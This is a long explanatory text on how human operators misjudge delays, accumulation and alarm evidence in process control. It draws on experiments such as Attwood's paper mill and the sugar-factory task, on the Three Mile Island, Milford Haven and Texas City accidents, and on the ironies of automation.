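Attwood (1969), in *The interaction between human and automatic control*, recorded almost the same pattern in a paper mill. Operators controlled the weight of the paper with a valve on the pulp supply, and learned the result when a reel came off the machine and somebody weighed samples. Adjusting the valve typically had no effect for about 3 minutes. The weight then changed gradually, with a time constant of about 20 minutes (the time to complete roughly 63 percent of the change).

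One night the schedule called for lighter paper, down from 22.9 to 21.3 pounds in the trade's units. When a new shift came on at 22:00, the operator closed the valve by a large amount. The next reel weighed 22.6, so the operator closed it further. The reel after that was exactly on target, but the following one was too light at 20.2. The operator opened the valve, got 22.1, and closed it again. The operator kept adjusting the valve back and forth until four in the morning, when it ended up in the same position as after the first adjustment.

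The operator's first move was therefore the right size, but the operator mistakenly judged it by a sample taken before the move had its full effect. Attwood found from interviews that all the operators knew there was a delay, but wrongly expected the weight to stay the same for a while and then jump to its new value. They therefore mistook a partial change for the final result.

The evidence comes from one night at one mill, and people who heard the paper presented interpreted the record differently. One speaker pointed out that the evening-shift operator had not touched the valve for three hours, although the paper being made was slightly heavy the whole time. The speaker thought that this operator had learned from experience how unreliable the samples were, and so left the valve alone.

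The swings seen on paper machines also occur in laboratory experiments. The psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman, who studied slow temperature control with J. E. Cooke, built a task with a time constant of 2 minutes. According to Attwood, people operating it by hand very easily set it swinging, with each swing taking about 10 minutes.

Attwood thought Crossman had overlooked the difference between a gradual response and a dead time, in which nothing happens. Attwood built a version with both. A kettle heated running water, which flowed through 18 feet of insulated copper pipe to a stirred tank with a thermometer. Subjects from the laboratory adjusted the kettle's voltage to raise the temperature, for example from 40°C to 55°C.

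One subject, whom Attwood picked as typical of the good ones, made wild adjustments and never got the process under control in the first trial. In the second trial, this subject took 70 minutes to do so. Systems engineers did slightly better, and many of them deliberately disturbed the process in the first trial to learn how it responded.

Attwood then let a fresh group adjust the voltage only once every five minutes, and most of them got the temperature under control even on their first trial. Another group could adjust it at any time but saw a chart of past temperatures instead of the thermometer, which helped even more. Many in this second group moved the control to the correct setting and waited. Attwood printed charts of selected subjects and gave no averages, so the size of these improvements is uncertain. The five-minute rule is, however, what the stability formula prescribes, because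 making fewer decisions per hour leaves fewer corrections waiting to take effect at any one time.

Andresen and Schmid's *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System* set out to separate two ways a chart could help an operator. It might reduce how much the operator has to remember, or reveal the pattern of the delay so that the operator can work out a better strategy. Only the second benefit should last once the operator no longer has the chart.

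Attwood also described a submarine display that shows where the vessel will be over the next seven minutes, and thought a similar prediction of paper weight would considerably improve the operators' control. Forecasts from learned models now serve the same purpose for operators.

### The cold store and the forest fire

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleague Reichert turned the problem into a computer game in the 1980s. The player manages a supermarket whose cold store has lost its automatic thermostat, and has to bring the temperature to 4°C with a manual regulator. The regulator's scale runs from 0 to 200 and does not correspond to degrees. The temperature responds to adjustments only after a delay.

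*Dynamic decision-making of airline pilots in low-fidelity simulation* (2020) reports how 478 working airline pilots, with an average of about 10,000 flying hours, performed in this game. Each pilot played for eight minutes while the computer recorded 89 readings. At the end, 61 percent of the pilots were not holding the temperature within 10 percent of the target.

Four judges, two of them pilots who had not played, sorted the players by the shape of their charts. About 30 percent were "Adaptors", who watched the temperature respond before they moved the regulator again. Another 35 percent were "Cautious" and made small adjustments continually, sometimes until the end. A further 11 percent changed strategy midway, and about 4 percent moved the regulator from one extreme to the other. The judges could not agree on the rest.

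Only 19 percent of the Adaptors missed the target range, compared with 89 percent of the Cautious. The gap is partly due to how the players were classified, since reaching and keeping the target was one of the criteria for an Adaptor. More surprisingly, small steps helped the Cautious very little. A player who takes small steps but never waits long enough to see the effect of one cannot learn how long the delay is.

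The pilots did somewhat better than the general population, in which an earlier study had found about 20 percent Adaptors, but no comparison group played under the same conditions as the pilots. The pilots who swung between extremes had spent fewer years in aviation than the Adaptors, although there were only 17 of them. Long experience with aircraft may help a little with an unfamiliar delayed process, but most of these pilots were still off target.

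Some delays are harder to handle than others. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer used a simulated forest fire in which players send out fire-fighting units that take time to arrive while the fire spreads. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder summarize the earlier results. Players coped with the travel time and quickly learned to respond fast and with many units, but they had considerable problems when orders took effect late or reports came back late. This may be because players can see the units travelling across the map but have to infer the other delays.

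Even when the delay was visible, people did not judge precisely how many units to send. In an experiment with ten students, a nearby fire needed one unit and a distant fire needed four. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the near fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They also moved nearly all their units to new positions before any fire had started. When a second experiment, with 40 students, prevented this for some of the fires, the players no longer distinguished between fires that needed few units and those that needed many.

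Brehmer and Nählinder concluded that people arrange matters so that they do not need to know the delays, rather than learning them. An operator does much the same by running the wastewater plant at 2.5 mg/L instead of 3.5. The extra margin allows for misjudged timing, but the town pays for the additional electricity.

Most delays in a wastewater plant are invisible. Operators cannot see the better-aerated water moving through the tank, and the display looks the same whether or not a correction is already under way.

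Telling people about a delay may not be enough for them to manage it well. In *Misperceptions of feedback in dynamic decision making* (Sterman, 1989), subjects managed a simulated economy by ordering equipment that arrived after a construction delay. They had complete information about the economy's structure and the current and past values of every variable, but the overwhelming majority still produced large and costly swings.

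Some evidence suggests that delay does not explain all poor control. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) varied the strength and delay of an unwanted side effect of the subjects' own actions. Stronger side effects made control worse, but Diehl could not show that longer delays did. The stability formula suggests that results may differ partly because a long delay does little harm when corrections are small but a great deal when they are large.

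### Levels that rise while the inflow falls

Operators also have to judge quantities that accumulate, such as the water in a storage basin. The level rises as long as more water flows in than out. Suppose that after a storm the flow into the basin falls from 900 to 700 cubic metres an hour while the pumps remove 600. The basin is still filling by 100 cubic metres an hour, even though the display shows the inflow falling steeply. An operator who takes the falling inflow as a sign that the danger has passed may let the basin overflow.

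Educated people often make this mistake. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) showed 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. All the students had taken calculus, and 71 percent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Nearly all could say when the most people entered (96 percent) and when the most left (95 percent). But only 44 percent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 percent when it was emptiest.

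The store is fullest when the two curves cross, because until then more people enter than leave. Finding that point takes no arithmetic, yet 29 percent of the students chose the minute when entries exceeded exits by the most, which is when the store was filling fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a level should follow the same pattern as the flow that feeds it.

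The researchers also tested whether the graph caused the errors, but other students still performed poorly when given fewer data points, bar charts, tables or text, more time, or modest rewards. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reports the same failure in an experiment with 400 participants.

But how often people fail depends on the question. In the first of these studies, in 2000, Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman gave graduate students a picture of a bathtub and graphs of its inflow and outflow, and asked them to draw the water level over time. The students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) scored an average of 83 percent on the simplest version, according to a footnote in Sterman's later paper *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, although later papers usually report that fewer than half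 succeeded.

That paper tested whether a half-term course on how such systems behave would correct the error. MIT students answered the department-store question on the first day and a different version of it in the ninth session, so that they could not answer from memory. They improved, although a minority still reasoned by correlation. The students knew that the course was about accumulation, and Sterman leaves open whether they would apply the lesson outside the classroom or remember it for long.

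None of these subjects ran a plant. Operators watch tanks fill and empty every day, and many displays show the level directly, so they may do better than students reading a graph. They are most likely to misjudge accumulated quantities that no instrument shows, such as the mass of bacteria in the aeration tank, which grows and shrinks over days or weeks.

### Skill without an explanation

People can also learn to control a process without being able to say how it works. The best-known evidence comes from a simulated sugar factory. The player sets the number of workers, from 100 to 1,200, and tries to produce 9,000 tons of sugar. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the hidden rule. With workers W counted in hundreds and production P in thousands of tons, the new production is

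P(t) = 2·W(t) − P(t−1),

within a range from 1 to 12. On about two-thirds of the turns, the computer also shifts the result up or down by one.

Common-sense decisions work badly under this rule. If production is 12,000 tons, which is too high, a sensible manager cuts the workforce to 800, and production falls to 4,000 tons, because 2 × 8 − 12 = 4. To land near the target, the player needs 1,000 or 1,100 workers, which gives 8,000 or 10,000 tons. Keeping the workforce constant does not help either. With 900 workers and a starting production of 6,000 tons, production keeps alternating between 12,000 and 6,000 tons, apart from the random shifts.

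*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments using tasks of this kind. Practice made people better at controlling the system but no better at answering written questions about it. Instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them.

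Berry and Broadbent also found that the better controllers tended to give worse answers. Some psychologists took this as evidence of two separate, competing kinds of learning, one conscious and one not. Buchner and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. Somebody who is good at reaching the target spends most of the game near it, and so sees few of the factory's other states. The questions covered the whole range of states, so worse controllers had seen more of the answers.

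Their experiments supported this explanation, within limits. In the first experiment, 38 students at the University of Bonn played two rounds of 30 turns each, and were on target for only about eight turns in the first round and nine in the second. The skill that people found hard to explain was therefore modest. *Applying Mathematical Optimization Methods to an ACT-R Instance-Based Learning Model* also describes players as better than chance but far from optimal. Up to 86 percent of players' first ten choices fitted a simple habit of starting with 700 to 900 workers, then changing the number by up to 200 when off target and by up to 100 when on it.

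*Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control* describes one account of such learning, in which people remember particular situations and what worked in them. When a similar situation comes up, they repeat the successful action. In this account, people have no general rule to report because they don't need one to choose an action.

If operators learn this way, their skill covers the conditions they have often met and may not extend to a new pump or an unusual load. Anyone who interviews operators to build their knowledge into a model, as the designers at the cardboard factory did, will also miss some of what a good operator does, and the explanations operators give may be wrong.

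### When an operator's intuition can be trusted

Most of these experiments gave people an hour or less with an unfamiliar process, so they are a poor test of the intuition of an operator with twenty years in a control room. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied experts such as firefighters, agreed in a 2009 paper that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

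A regular process is not enough for operators to develop accurate intuition if the feedback comes late. Attwood estimated that the paper-machine operators had changed the weight hundreds or thousands of times, yet they still misread the response. Shift work makes the problem worse. If a shift at the wastewater plant ends at 22:00, an operator who adds air at 21:00 leaves before the effect reaches the outlet at midnight, and the result is seen by a colleague who did not make the decision.

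| Task | Is the process regular? | Does practice bring prompt feedback? | How far to trust intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a flow with a hand valve | Yes | Yes, within seconds | Far |
| Choosing the first valve move for a familiar change of product | Yes | Late, but the operator repeats it often | Fairly far for the size of the move |
| Making further corrections in the next hours | Yes | Late, and mixed with the effects of earlier corrections | Little, without a chart or forecast |
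| Managing the mass of bacteria over several weeks | Partly | No, the result comes many shifts later | Little |
| Responding to a rare upset | Often not | Hardly any practice outside a simulator | Little, unless training has covered something similar |

The second and third rows describe parts of the same job. Attwood thought an operator could change the weight of the paper better than a simple automatic controller, because the operator knows roughly which valve setting the new weight needs and can go straight to it. A simple controller only reacts to errors. Attwood added that more sophisticated automatic control did not have this weakness. The operator is much less reliable at the small corrections that follow the change, which are easier to automate.

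Experience seems to change how operators think. In *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, Bainbridge (1974) asked experienced operators and university students to think aloud while sharing out electricity among five simulated steel furnaces. The furnaces could use no more than a fixed amount in each half-hour, so an operator who saw high consumption had to work out whether it would soon fall anyway because a furnace was about to finish a stage.

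At first, the students cut the power whenever consumption was too high. The experienced operators predicted what each furnace would do next and often decided in advance how to respond. Yet the two groups differed little on measures of control behaviour. Experienced operators sometimes acted on an outdated prediction because they had missed a later change that made the action unnecessary. Power consumption in this task responded in proportion to the setting, so the experiment did not test whether experience helps with a long delay.

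Evidence from working plants is mixed and mostly anecdotal. In instrumentation.co.za's *Control loop* (2018), a control engineer recalls refinery operators who tried to hold a slow column temperature steady by hand and usually made it swing above and below its target. In the discussion of Attwood's paper, I. B. Sanborn reported that operators new to a wood-pulp digester corrected too much, while experienced paper-machine crews generally corrected too little. Correcting too little is the safer mistake in a noisy process with a delay. Another participant, N. K. Bridge, had seen an operator begin to make more and larger changes by hand after watching a computer control the valve.

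Some industries use statistical process control, a method that uses the normal scatter of a process to decide when something has really changed. Under this method, workers should not adjust a process without an instruction based on data. *What is the role of expert intuition in process control?* (2020) contrasts this rule with workplaces that encourage workers to use their own judgement because they know the process well. It calls their practice "expert intuitive process control" and proposes a framework for deciding where each approach is likely to be useful. The framework is based on observations of industry practice, which show that operators rely on intuition but not how often they are right.

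Deming's funnel supports the strict rule only when the process is stable and the operator knows nothing beyond the last reading. An operator at the wastewater plant who hears that a factory upstream is about to empty its tanks can add air before ammonium rises at the outlet. The calculation against correcting does not apply in this case because the operator is responding to the cause of a coming change rather than to noise.

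Training can supply some of the feedback that comes too late in a slow plant. A simulator can run three hours of plant time in a few seconds, so a trainee sees the result of each change while still remembering the reason for it. Attwood brought papermakers to the laboratory to see the kettle experiment and gave lectures based on it. He said that explaining the real nature of the delay helped them considerably, but gave no measurements. Berry and Broadbent's results suggest that a lecture alone may improve what operators say about a process more than how they run it, and that trainees should also talk through their decisions while they practise.

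## How operators misread evidence when something goes wrong

In the errors described so far, the operator knew what the problem was but misjudged how the plant would respond. In an upset, the operator first has to work out what is wrong, often from readings that fit more than one explanation.

### From noticing to acting

A diagnosis has four steps: the operator notices that something is wrong, explains it, checks the explanation and acts on it. Suppose ammonium at the outlet of the invented wastewater plant climbs from 3.1 to 3.8 mg/L in one morning, and an alarm sounds. Whether the operator notices depends partly on how often that alarm has been false. The typical error at this step is base-rate neglect, or judging from the evidence at hand while ignoring how common the problem is.

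The operator then looks for a cause. Strong sewage comes to mind first because it is the usual cause, and it is a sensible first guess. But the operator may anchor on it, staying too close to that guess when later evidence supports another cause. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45 when it had stopped at 65. The experiment is only an analogy, because an operator starts from an explanation rather than a number. Researchers who study control rooms often call the operator's error fixation.

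Confirmation bias occurs when an operator checks a guess by looking for evidence that fits it. A high reading from the inflow sensor fits the guess that more ammonium is entering the plant, but the reading could be just as high if a factory had released a solvent that killed the bacteria. The oxygen dissolved in the tank is a better check. With a constant air supply, the oxygen level falls if the bacteria are using more oxygen to convert the extra ammonium, and rises if they are dead and using none.

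Suppose that 5 of every 100 mornings when something goes wrong involve a solvent, and that oxygen rises on 90 percent of those mornings and on 5 percent of the rest. Oxygen then rises on 4.5 mornings with a solvent and 4.75 without one, so an operator who sees it rise should raise the probability of a solvent from 5 percent to about 49 percent. If a high inflow reading is equally likely with or without a solvent, it leaves the probability at 5 percent.

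In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed that people prefer evidence that fits what they already think. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and let them test other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increased. Most students tested sets, such as 8, 10, 12, that fitted a narrower guess, and only six named the right rule at the first attempt. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha later pointed out that testing cases you expect to fit is often a good strategy. In a plant, this strategy fails when a rival explanation predicts the same reading.

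Overconfidence, or more certainty than a person's accuracy justifies, does most of its harm at the last step, when the operator acts on a diagnosis. An operator who is sure that the sewage is the cause adds air and stops looking for other causes. The outlet takes three hours to respond, so if the extra air fails, the outlet readings won't show it until the afternoon.

### What one alarm is worth

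Consider a fault that is present in 1 of every 1,000 hours. A detector catches 99 percent of faults and alarms falsely in 1 percent of healthy hours. Over 100,000 hours, the plant has 100 hours with the fault, and the detector alarms in 99 of them. It also alarms in 999 of the 99,900 healthy hours. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 percent, mean a fault. The same calculation in Bayes' rule is

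P(fault | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

Many people expect a figure close to 99 percent. In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School a similar question about a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people and a test with a 5 percent false positive rate. Nearly half answered that a positive result meant a 95 percent chance of disease. Eleven gave the right answer, which is about 2 percent.

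Operators can learn from experience, without Bayes' rule, that most alarms are false. In a year of continuous running, the detector would give about 88 false alarms and 9 real ones, and anyone who responded to them all would soon expect to find nothing wrong. These figures depend heavily on some of the assumptions and hardly at all on others.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm means a fault |
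|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The detector catches every fault | 9% |
| The fault is five times as common | 33% |
| False alarms occur in 0.1% of healthy hours instead of 1% | 50% |
| A second, independent detector of the same quality also alarms | 91% |

The third row matters because faults are more common at some times than at others. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation. An operator who has learned over months of steady running to dismiss an alarm will discount it too heavily during startup.

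Whether it is rational to discount an alarm also depends on the cost of responding. With a 9 percent chance of a fault, a response is worthwhile on average if the loss it prevents is more than about 11 times its cost. Shutting down a refinery unit on one such alarm may not meet that threshold, but checking a second instrument takes a minute and nearly always meets it. It is therefore rational to distrust the alarm and still look at the second instrument.

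In experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that most subjects responded to alarms about as often as the alarms had been true. If 9 percent of alarms are true, an operator who did this and could not tell true alarms from false ones would ignore 91 percent of the real faults.

The calculation covers one alarm at a time. In a serious upset, one fault pushes many quantities past their limits. Most of the alarms may then be true, and discounting alarms in general does not help the operator find the few that point to the cause.

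### Ranges that are too narrow

Researchers measure overconfidence by asking people for a range and how sure they are that it contains the true value, then counting how often it does. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa did this with Harvard students in the late 1960s, using quantities such as the number of foreign cars imported into the United States. The students gave ranges they were 98 percent sure of, so about 2 percent of the true values should have fallen outside, but roughly 40 percent did. After the students saw their results and tried again, about a fifth of the values still fell outside.

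Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips later reviewed studies of this kind, which together contained nearly 15,000 judgements. People's 98 percent ranges contained the answer about 68 percent of the time. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) asked for 80 percent ranges and found that these contained the answer roughly 40 to 60 percent of the time, depending on how they asked the question. Asking separately for a low and a high estimate gave better results than asking for a range. Some ranges were only 40 percent as wide as they needed to be.

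These were mostly general-knowledge questions, and an operator knows the plant far better than a student knows car imports. But experts can still be overconfident, because they may simply give narrower ranges. Feedback seems to matter more than knowledge. Weather forecasters state probabilities every day and soon learn what happened, and their rain forecasts are often well calibrated. Operators rarely write down a range for a future reading, so they don't get this feedback.

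### Three Mile Island, 1979

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

The operators saw the water level rise in the pressuriser, a tank that holds water below a cushion of steam and keeps the reactor's cooling system under pressure. A high level there normally means that the whole system has plenty of water. But the system was emptying through the open valve at the top of this tank, so water rose towards the opening, and steam forming in the reactor later pushed more water into the tank. A panel light also suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system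 had signalled it to close.

The operators at Three Mile Island believed the system held too much water. They had been trained never to let it fill completely, because pressure then becomes hard to control. So they cut emergency water injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) accepted that the accident would have stayed relatively insignificant if the emergency cooling had remained on.

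Several readings contradicted the crew's belief that the system was filling up, but they found a separate, harmless explanation for each and kept their diagnosis. Pressure kept falling, which does not fit a system that is filling up. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, and a procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. The shift supervisor later remembered a reading of about 230°F, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But the pipe had often read close to 200°F because of a small leak, and the crew assumed the extra heat was left over from when the valve first opened.

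Someone finally closed a backup valve at 6:22. Testimony differs on whether a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it or the crew had run out of other ideas. By then the top of the reactor core was above the water, and the damage continued.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. By late morning the staff had shut down every unit except the one that cracks heavy oil. Direction risques chimiques' *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a Belgian government summary, traces the accident to a low-level alarm in that unit, after which several valves closed. When the level recovered, one of them failed to reopen.

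The operators' screens showed this valve as open. They had no single display of the whole process where they could have noticed that liquid was entering a column but not leaving it. They believed the screen, and over the next few hours several vessels overfilled. When they later tried to open the valve, the control system still showed it as open, according to Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*. Eventually they realised there was a problem and vented the excess to the flare, which burns off unwanted gas. The flare system could not take that much, and a corroded pipe broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour. The explosion injured 26 people, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

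In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. Nobody can notice, explain and check anything at that rate. At best, an operator can silence the alarms and keep working from the explanation they already have.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by the British safety regulator HSE, describes a false valve reading, poor maintenance, displays that gave no overview, and too many alarms. It also says that staff had modified the plant without assessing the consequences and tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

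### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were starting up a 170-foot tower that separated light from heavy hydrocarbons. The instrument that measured the liquid level covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, and the night shift had filled the tower past the top of it. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the accident, but a second, independent alarm never sounded.

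The day-shift operator running the unit from the control room saw a level reading of 97 percent when the startup resumed. The reading slowly fell over the next three hours. The CSB later calculated the true level.

| Time | Instrument reading | Height implied by the reading (feet) | True level (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 8.65 | 67 |
| 11:50 | 88% | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 | 80% | 8.0 | 140 |
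| 13:04 | 78% | 7.9 | 158 |

The instrument was completely under liquid, so it responded to the liquid's density instead of its height. The reading fell because the liquid became less dense as it warmed.

The board operator reasonably believed the reading, because in earlier startups the level had dropped as the tower heated up. Crews therefore habitually kept the level well above the 50 percent that the written procedure required, so that the pump at the bottom would not run dry. This habit also made the first alarm, which sounded at 72 percent, less useful as a warning, because if operators regularly fill a tower past the alarm point on purpose, the alarm also sounds in startups that go well.

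The operator kept the outlet valve closed and went on feeding the tower at about 20,000 barrels a day. At 12:41 the pressure rose because the liquid was compressing the gas above it. The crew attributed this to overheating, which had happened in earlier startups, so they vented some gas and reduced the heat. The board operator also became concerned that nothing was leaving the tower and began to open the outlet. This was the right correction, but it came late. The hot liquid flowing out passed through a heat exchanger and rapidly warmed the incoming feed. The tower's contents expanded and boiled, and at 13:14 they overflowed. Liquid shot from a vent stack and vaporised, and the vapour exploded at 13:20, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

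Comparing how much liquid had entered the tower with how much had left would have exposed the error. With the outlet valve shut, more than 2,000 barrels had entered and almost nothing had left, so the level could not have been falling. The board operator said he knew the valve was shut. The students made a similar mistake about the department store, but the operator also had an instrument showing the wrong answer. His screen showed the flow of product out of the unit but not the flow of liquid into it, and the outflow reading was wrong, at about 4,100 barrels a day.

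### The hindsight objection

The accident researchers James Reason, David Woods and Sidney Dekker distrust explanations of this kind. An investigator who knows that a valve was open can easily pick out the readings that pointed to it. The crew saw those readings among hundreds of others, without knowing which would matter. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who learn how an event ended judge that outcome to have been more likely, and do not notice that knowing it has changed their judgement.

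Reason argued that operators mostly inherit faults that designers, managers and maintenance departments created long before. Dekker holds that what people did made sense to them, given their goals, their knowledge and where their attention was, and that an investigator has to reconstruct the situation as they saw it. Both think an inquiry should begin with "human error" and go on to explain it, but that too many inquiries end once they have found it.

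"Confirmation bias", like "human error", is a label people apply once they know the outcome. When a crew sticks to its diagnosis despite odd readings, critics credit its experience if the diagnosis turns out to be right and call the same behaviour a bias if it turns out to be wrong. They should rely on facts that existed before the outcome was known, such as what the displays showed, what other crews had done and who had given a warning.

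At Three Mile Island, these facts mostly support the objection. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressuriser level rose while pressure fell, and those operators also interfered with the emergency injection. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that an engineer at the manufacturer, an official at the regulator and an engineer at another utility had all warned of the danger more than a year before the accident. None of their warnings reached the people who ran the plants.

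The control room made the plant's condition harder to judge. Some key indicators were on the back of the panel, more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the printer that logged them ran more than an hour behind. The commission also found the training deficient and the procedures confusing, and it considered such an accident "eventually inevitable".

The regulator also neglected base rates. It had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, although a 1974 study had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could be just as damaging. By that study's figures, the industry should have expected an accident like this one within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

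The commission still called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident. At Davis-Besse, someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. That reactor was running at only 9 percent power, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a crew could find the leak. The misleading level explains why the operators formed the wrong belief, but it doesn't fully explain why they kept it for over two hours while the evidence against it grew.

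The objection is strongest at Milford Haven, where the screen showed a closed valve as open. Believing a valve indicator is not a bias. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research body, also records that the operators did not know the valve had stuck and that the screens made the cause hard to understand. But this does not explain the decision to keep the unit running, because the operators did not need to know which valve had failed to shut it down. Confidence in a recovery and pressure to keep producing may each have contributed.

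The parties disagreed most openly about Texas City. BP's *Texas City investigation report* cites failure to follow the startup procedure and a lack of applied skills among managers and operators. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), the company stood by its claim that personnel failures had played a major role. The CSB instead found organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the company.

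The record from before the accident supports CSB's account over BP's. Operators had reported that the level instrument was inaccurate and that the sight glass, used to see the liquid directly, was too dirty to read. Supervisors put off repairing the instrument until after the startup. When technicians began to test the critical alarms, a supervisor told them there was no time, then initialled the form to confirm that the checks were complete. An experienced supervisor left for a family emergency at 10:47, and nobody who knew the unit took over. Most of the 19 startups in the previous five years had also departed from the written procedures, so BP was blaming this crew for what had become normal practice.

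The objection is therefore right about blame and largely right about remedies, but the biases remain. In two of the accidents, a normally informative instrument led operators to a wrong first explanation, and they then interpreted new evidence, such as the hot pipe or the rising pressure, in a way that preserved it. A better display prevents the wrong first explanation. But operators can still fit new evidence to a wrong explanation when they use any display that is sometimes wrong, including a forecast from a learned model. Following automation too readily is a separate problem.

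### Changing the alarms instead of the people

If displays and alarms cause many of these errors, changing them should reduce errors among similar people. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. One group had the basic alarm system. The second had alarm rationalisation, which filters out the less important alarms. The third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had all this plus AI support that detected faults early and suggested recovery steps.

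In two simpler scenarios, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone. In the third, many alarms went off at once while the reactor was at risk of overheating. Filtering the alarms significantly reduced the error rate compared with the basic system, but adding on-screen procedures or AI support did not significantly change it further.

Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to the 87 participants whose data they could use, and estimated each group's chance of success in the flood. One model gave 22 percent with basic alarms, 52 percent with filtered alarms and 31 percent with everything including the AI. The other gave 31, 38 and 45 percent. Filtered alarms had a higher estimate than basic alarms in both models, but the group with the AI was below the filtered-alarm group in one and above it in the other, so the study doesn't establish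 whether the AI helped or hurt.

The researchers then tried to predict errors from data that a control system already records. The number of alarms was the best predictor in the better of the two models, ahead of the scenario. How quickly a participant first reacted did not predict errors, perhaps because a fast response doesn't help when the diagnosis is wrong. A high alarm count is partly a result of error, though, because mistaken actions set off further alarms.

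The better model classified 89.5 percent of cases correctly. A model that always predicted success would have scored about 72 percent, because that share of the cases were successes. The better model caught 78 percent of errors and gave a false warning in about 6 percent of successful cases. When it predicted an error, it was right 84 percent of the time, but this figure depends on the base rate, like the 9 percent in the alarm calculation. If only 1 in 100 alarm episodes in a working plant ended in an error, a warning from the same model would be right about 12 percent of the time, and supervisors would soon learn to discount it.

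Students in a simulator may also differ from experienced crews. In 1984, Woods reported on 23 experienced nuclear crews in 99 simulated emergencies. The crews caught about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions but none of their mistaken diagnoses, which only people from outside the crew noticed. The study did not measure anchoring or confirmation bias separately, and poor displays could have caused some of this pattern. But it gives plants a practical reason to call in someone from outside the crew during an upset, and to show them the readings before the crew explains what it thinks is wrong.

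## How supervising automation changes the operator

Software that detects faults early and identifies their cause could help a crew stuck on a wrong diagnosis. But it takes over work that used to keep operators in practice. Operators who mostly supervise may become worse at controlling the plant themselves. They may also check the software too little, or ignore it when it is right.

### The work that automation leaves

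*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible, but still leaves them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, usually when the process is hardest to control.

Taking over from an automatic controller requires manual skill, which declines without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few steps, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After years of watching the controller, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. They may also be unable to tell whether a bad reading comes from the original fault or from their own badly timed correction.

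Knowledge of the process fades too. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned their skills on manual plants, and that later generations would not have those skills. Most of the operators who trained on manual plants have probably retired by now.

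Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller does not have that time. At the invented wastewater plant, someone who takes over at 10:00 needs to know how the controller changed the air supply at 08:00 and 09:00, because the effects of those changes have not yet reached the outlet.

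Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms therefore have to detect most problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge a controller's decisions, a task Bainbridge called impossible. The owner installed the controller because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so the operator cannot repeat its calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the owner automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, the same judgement is a poor check on them.

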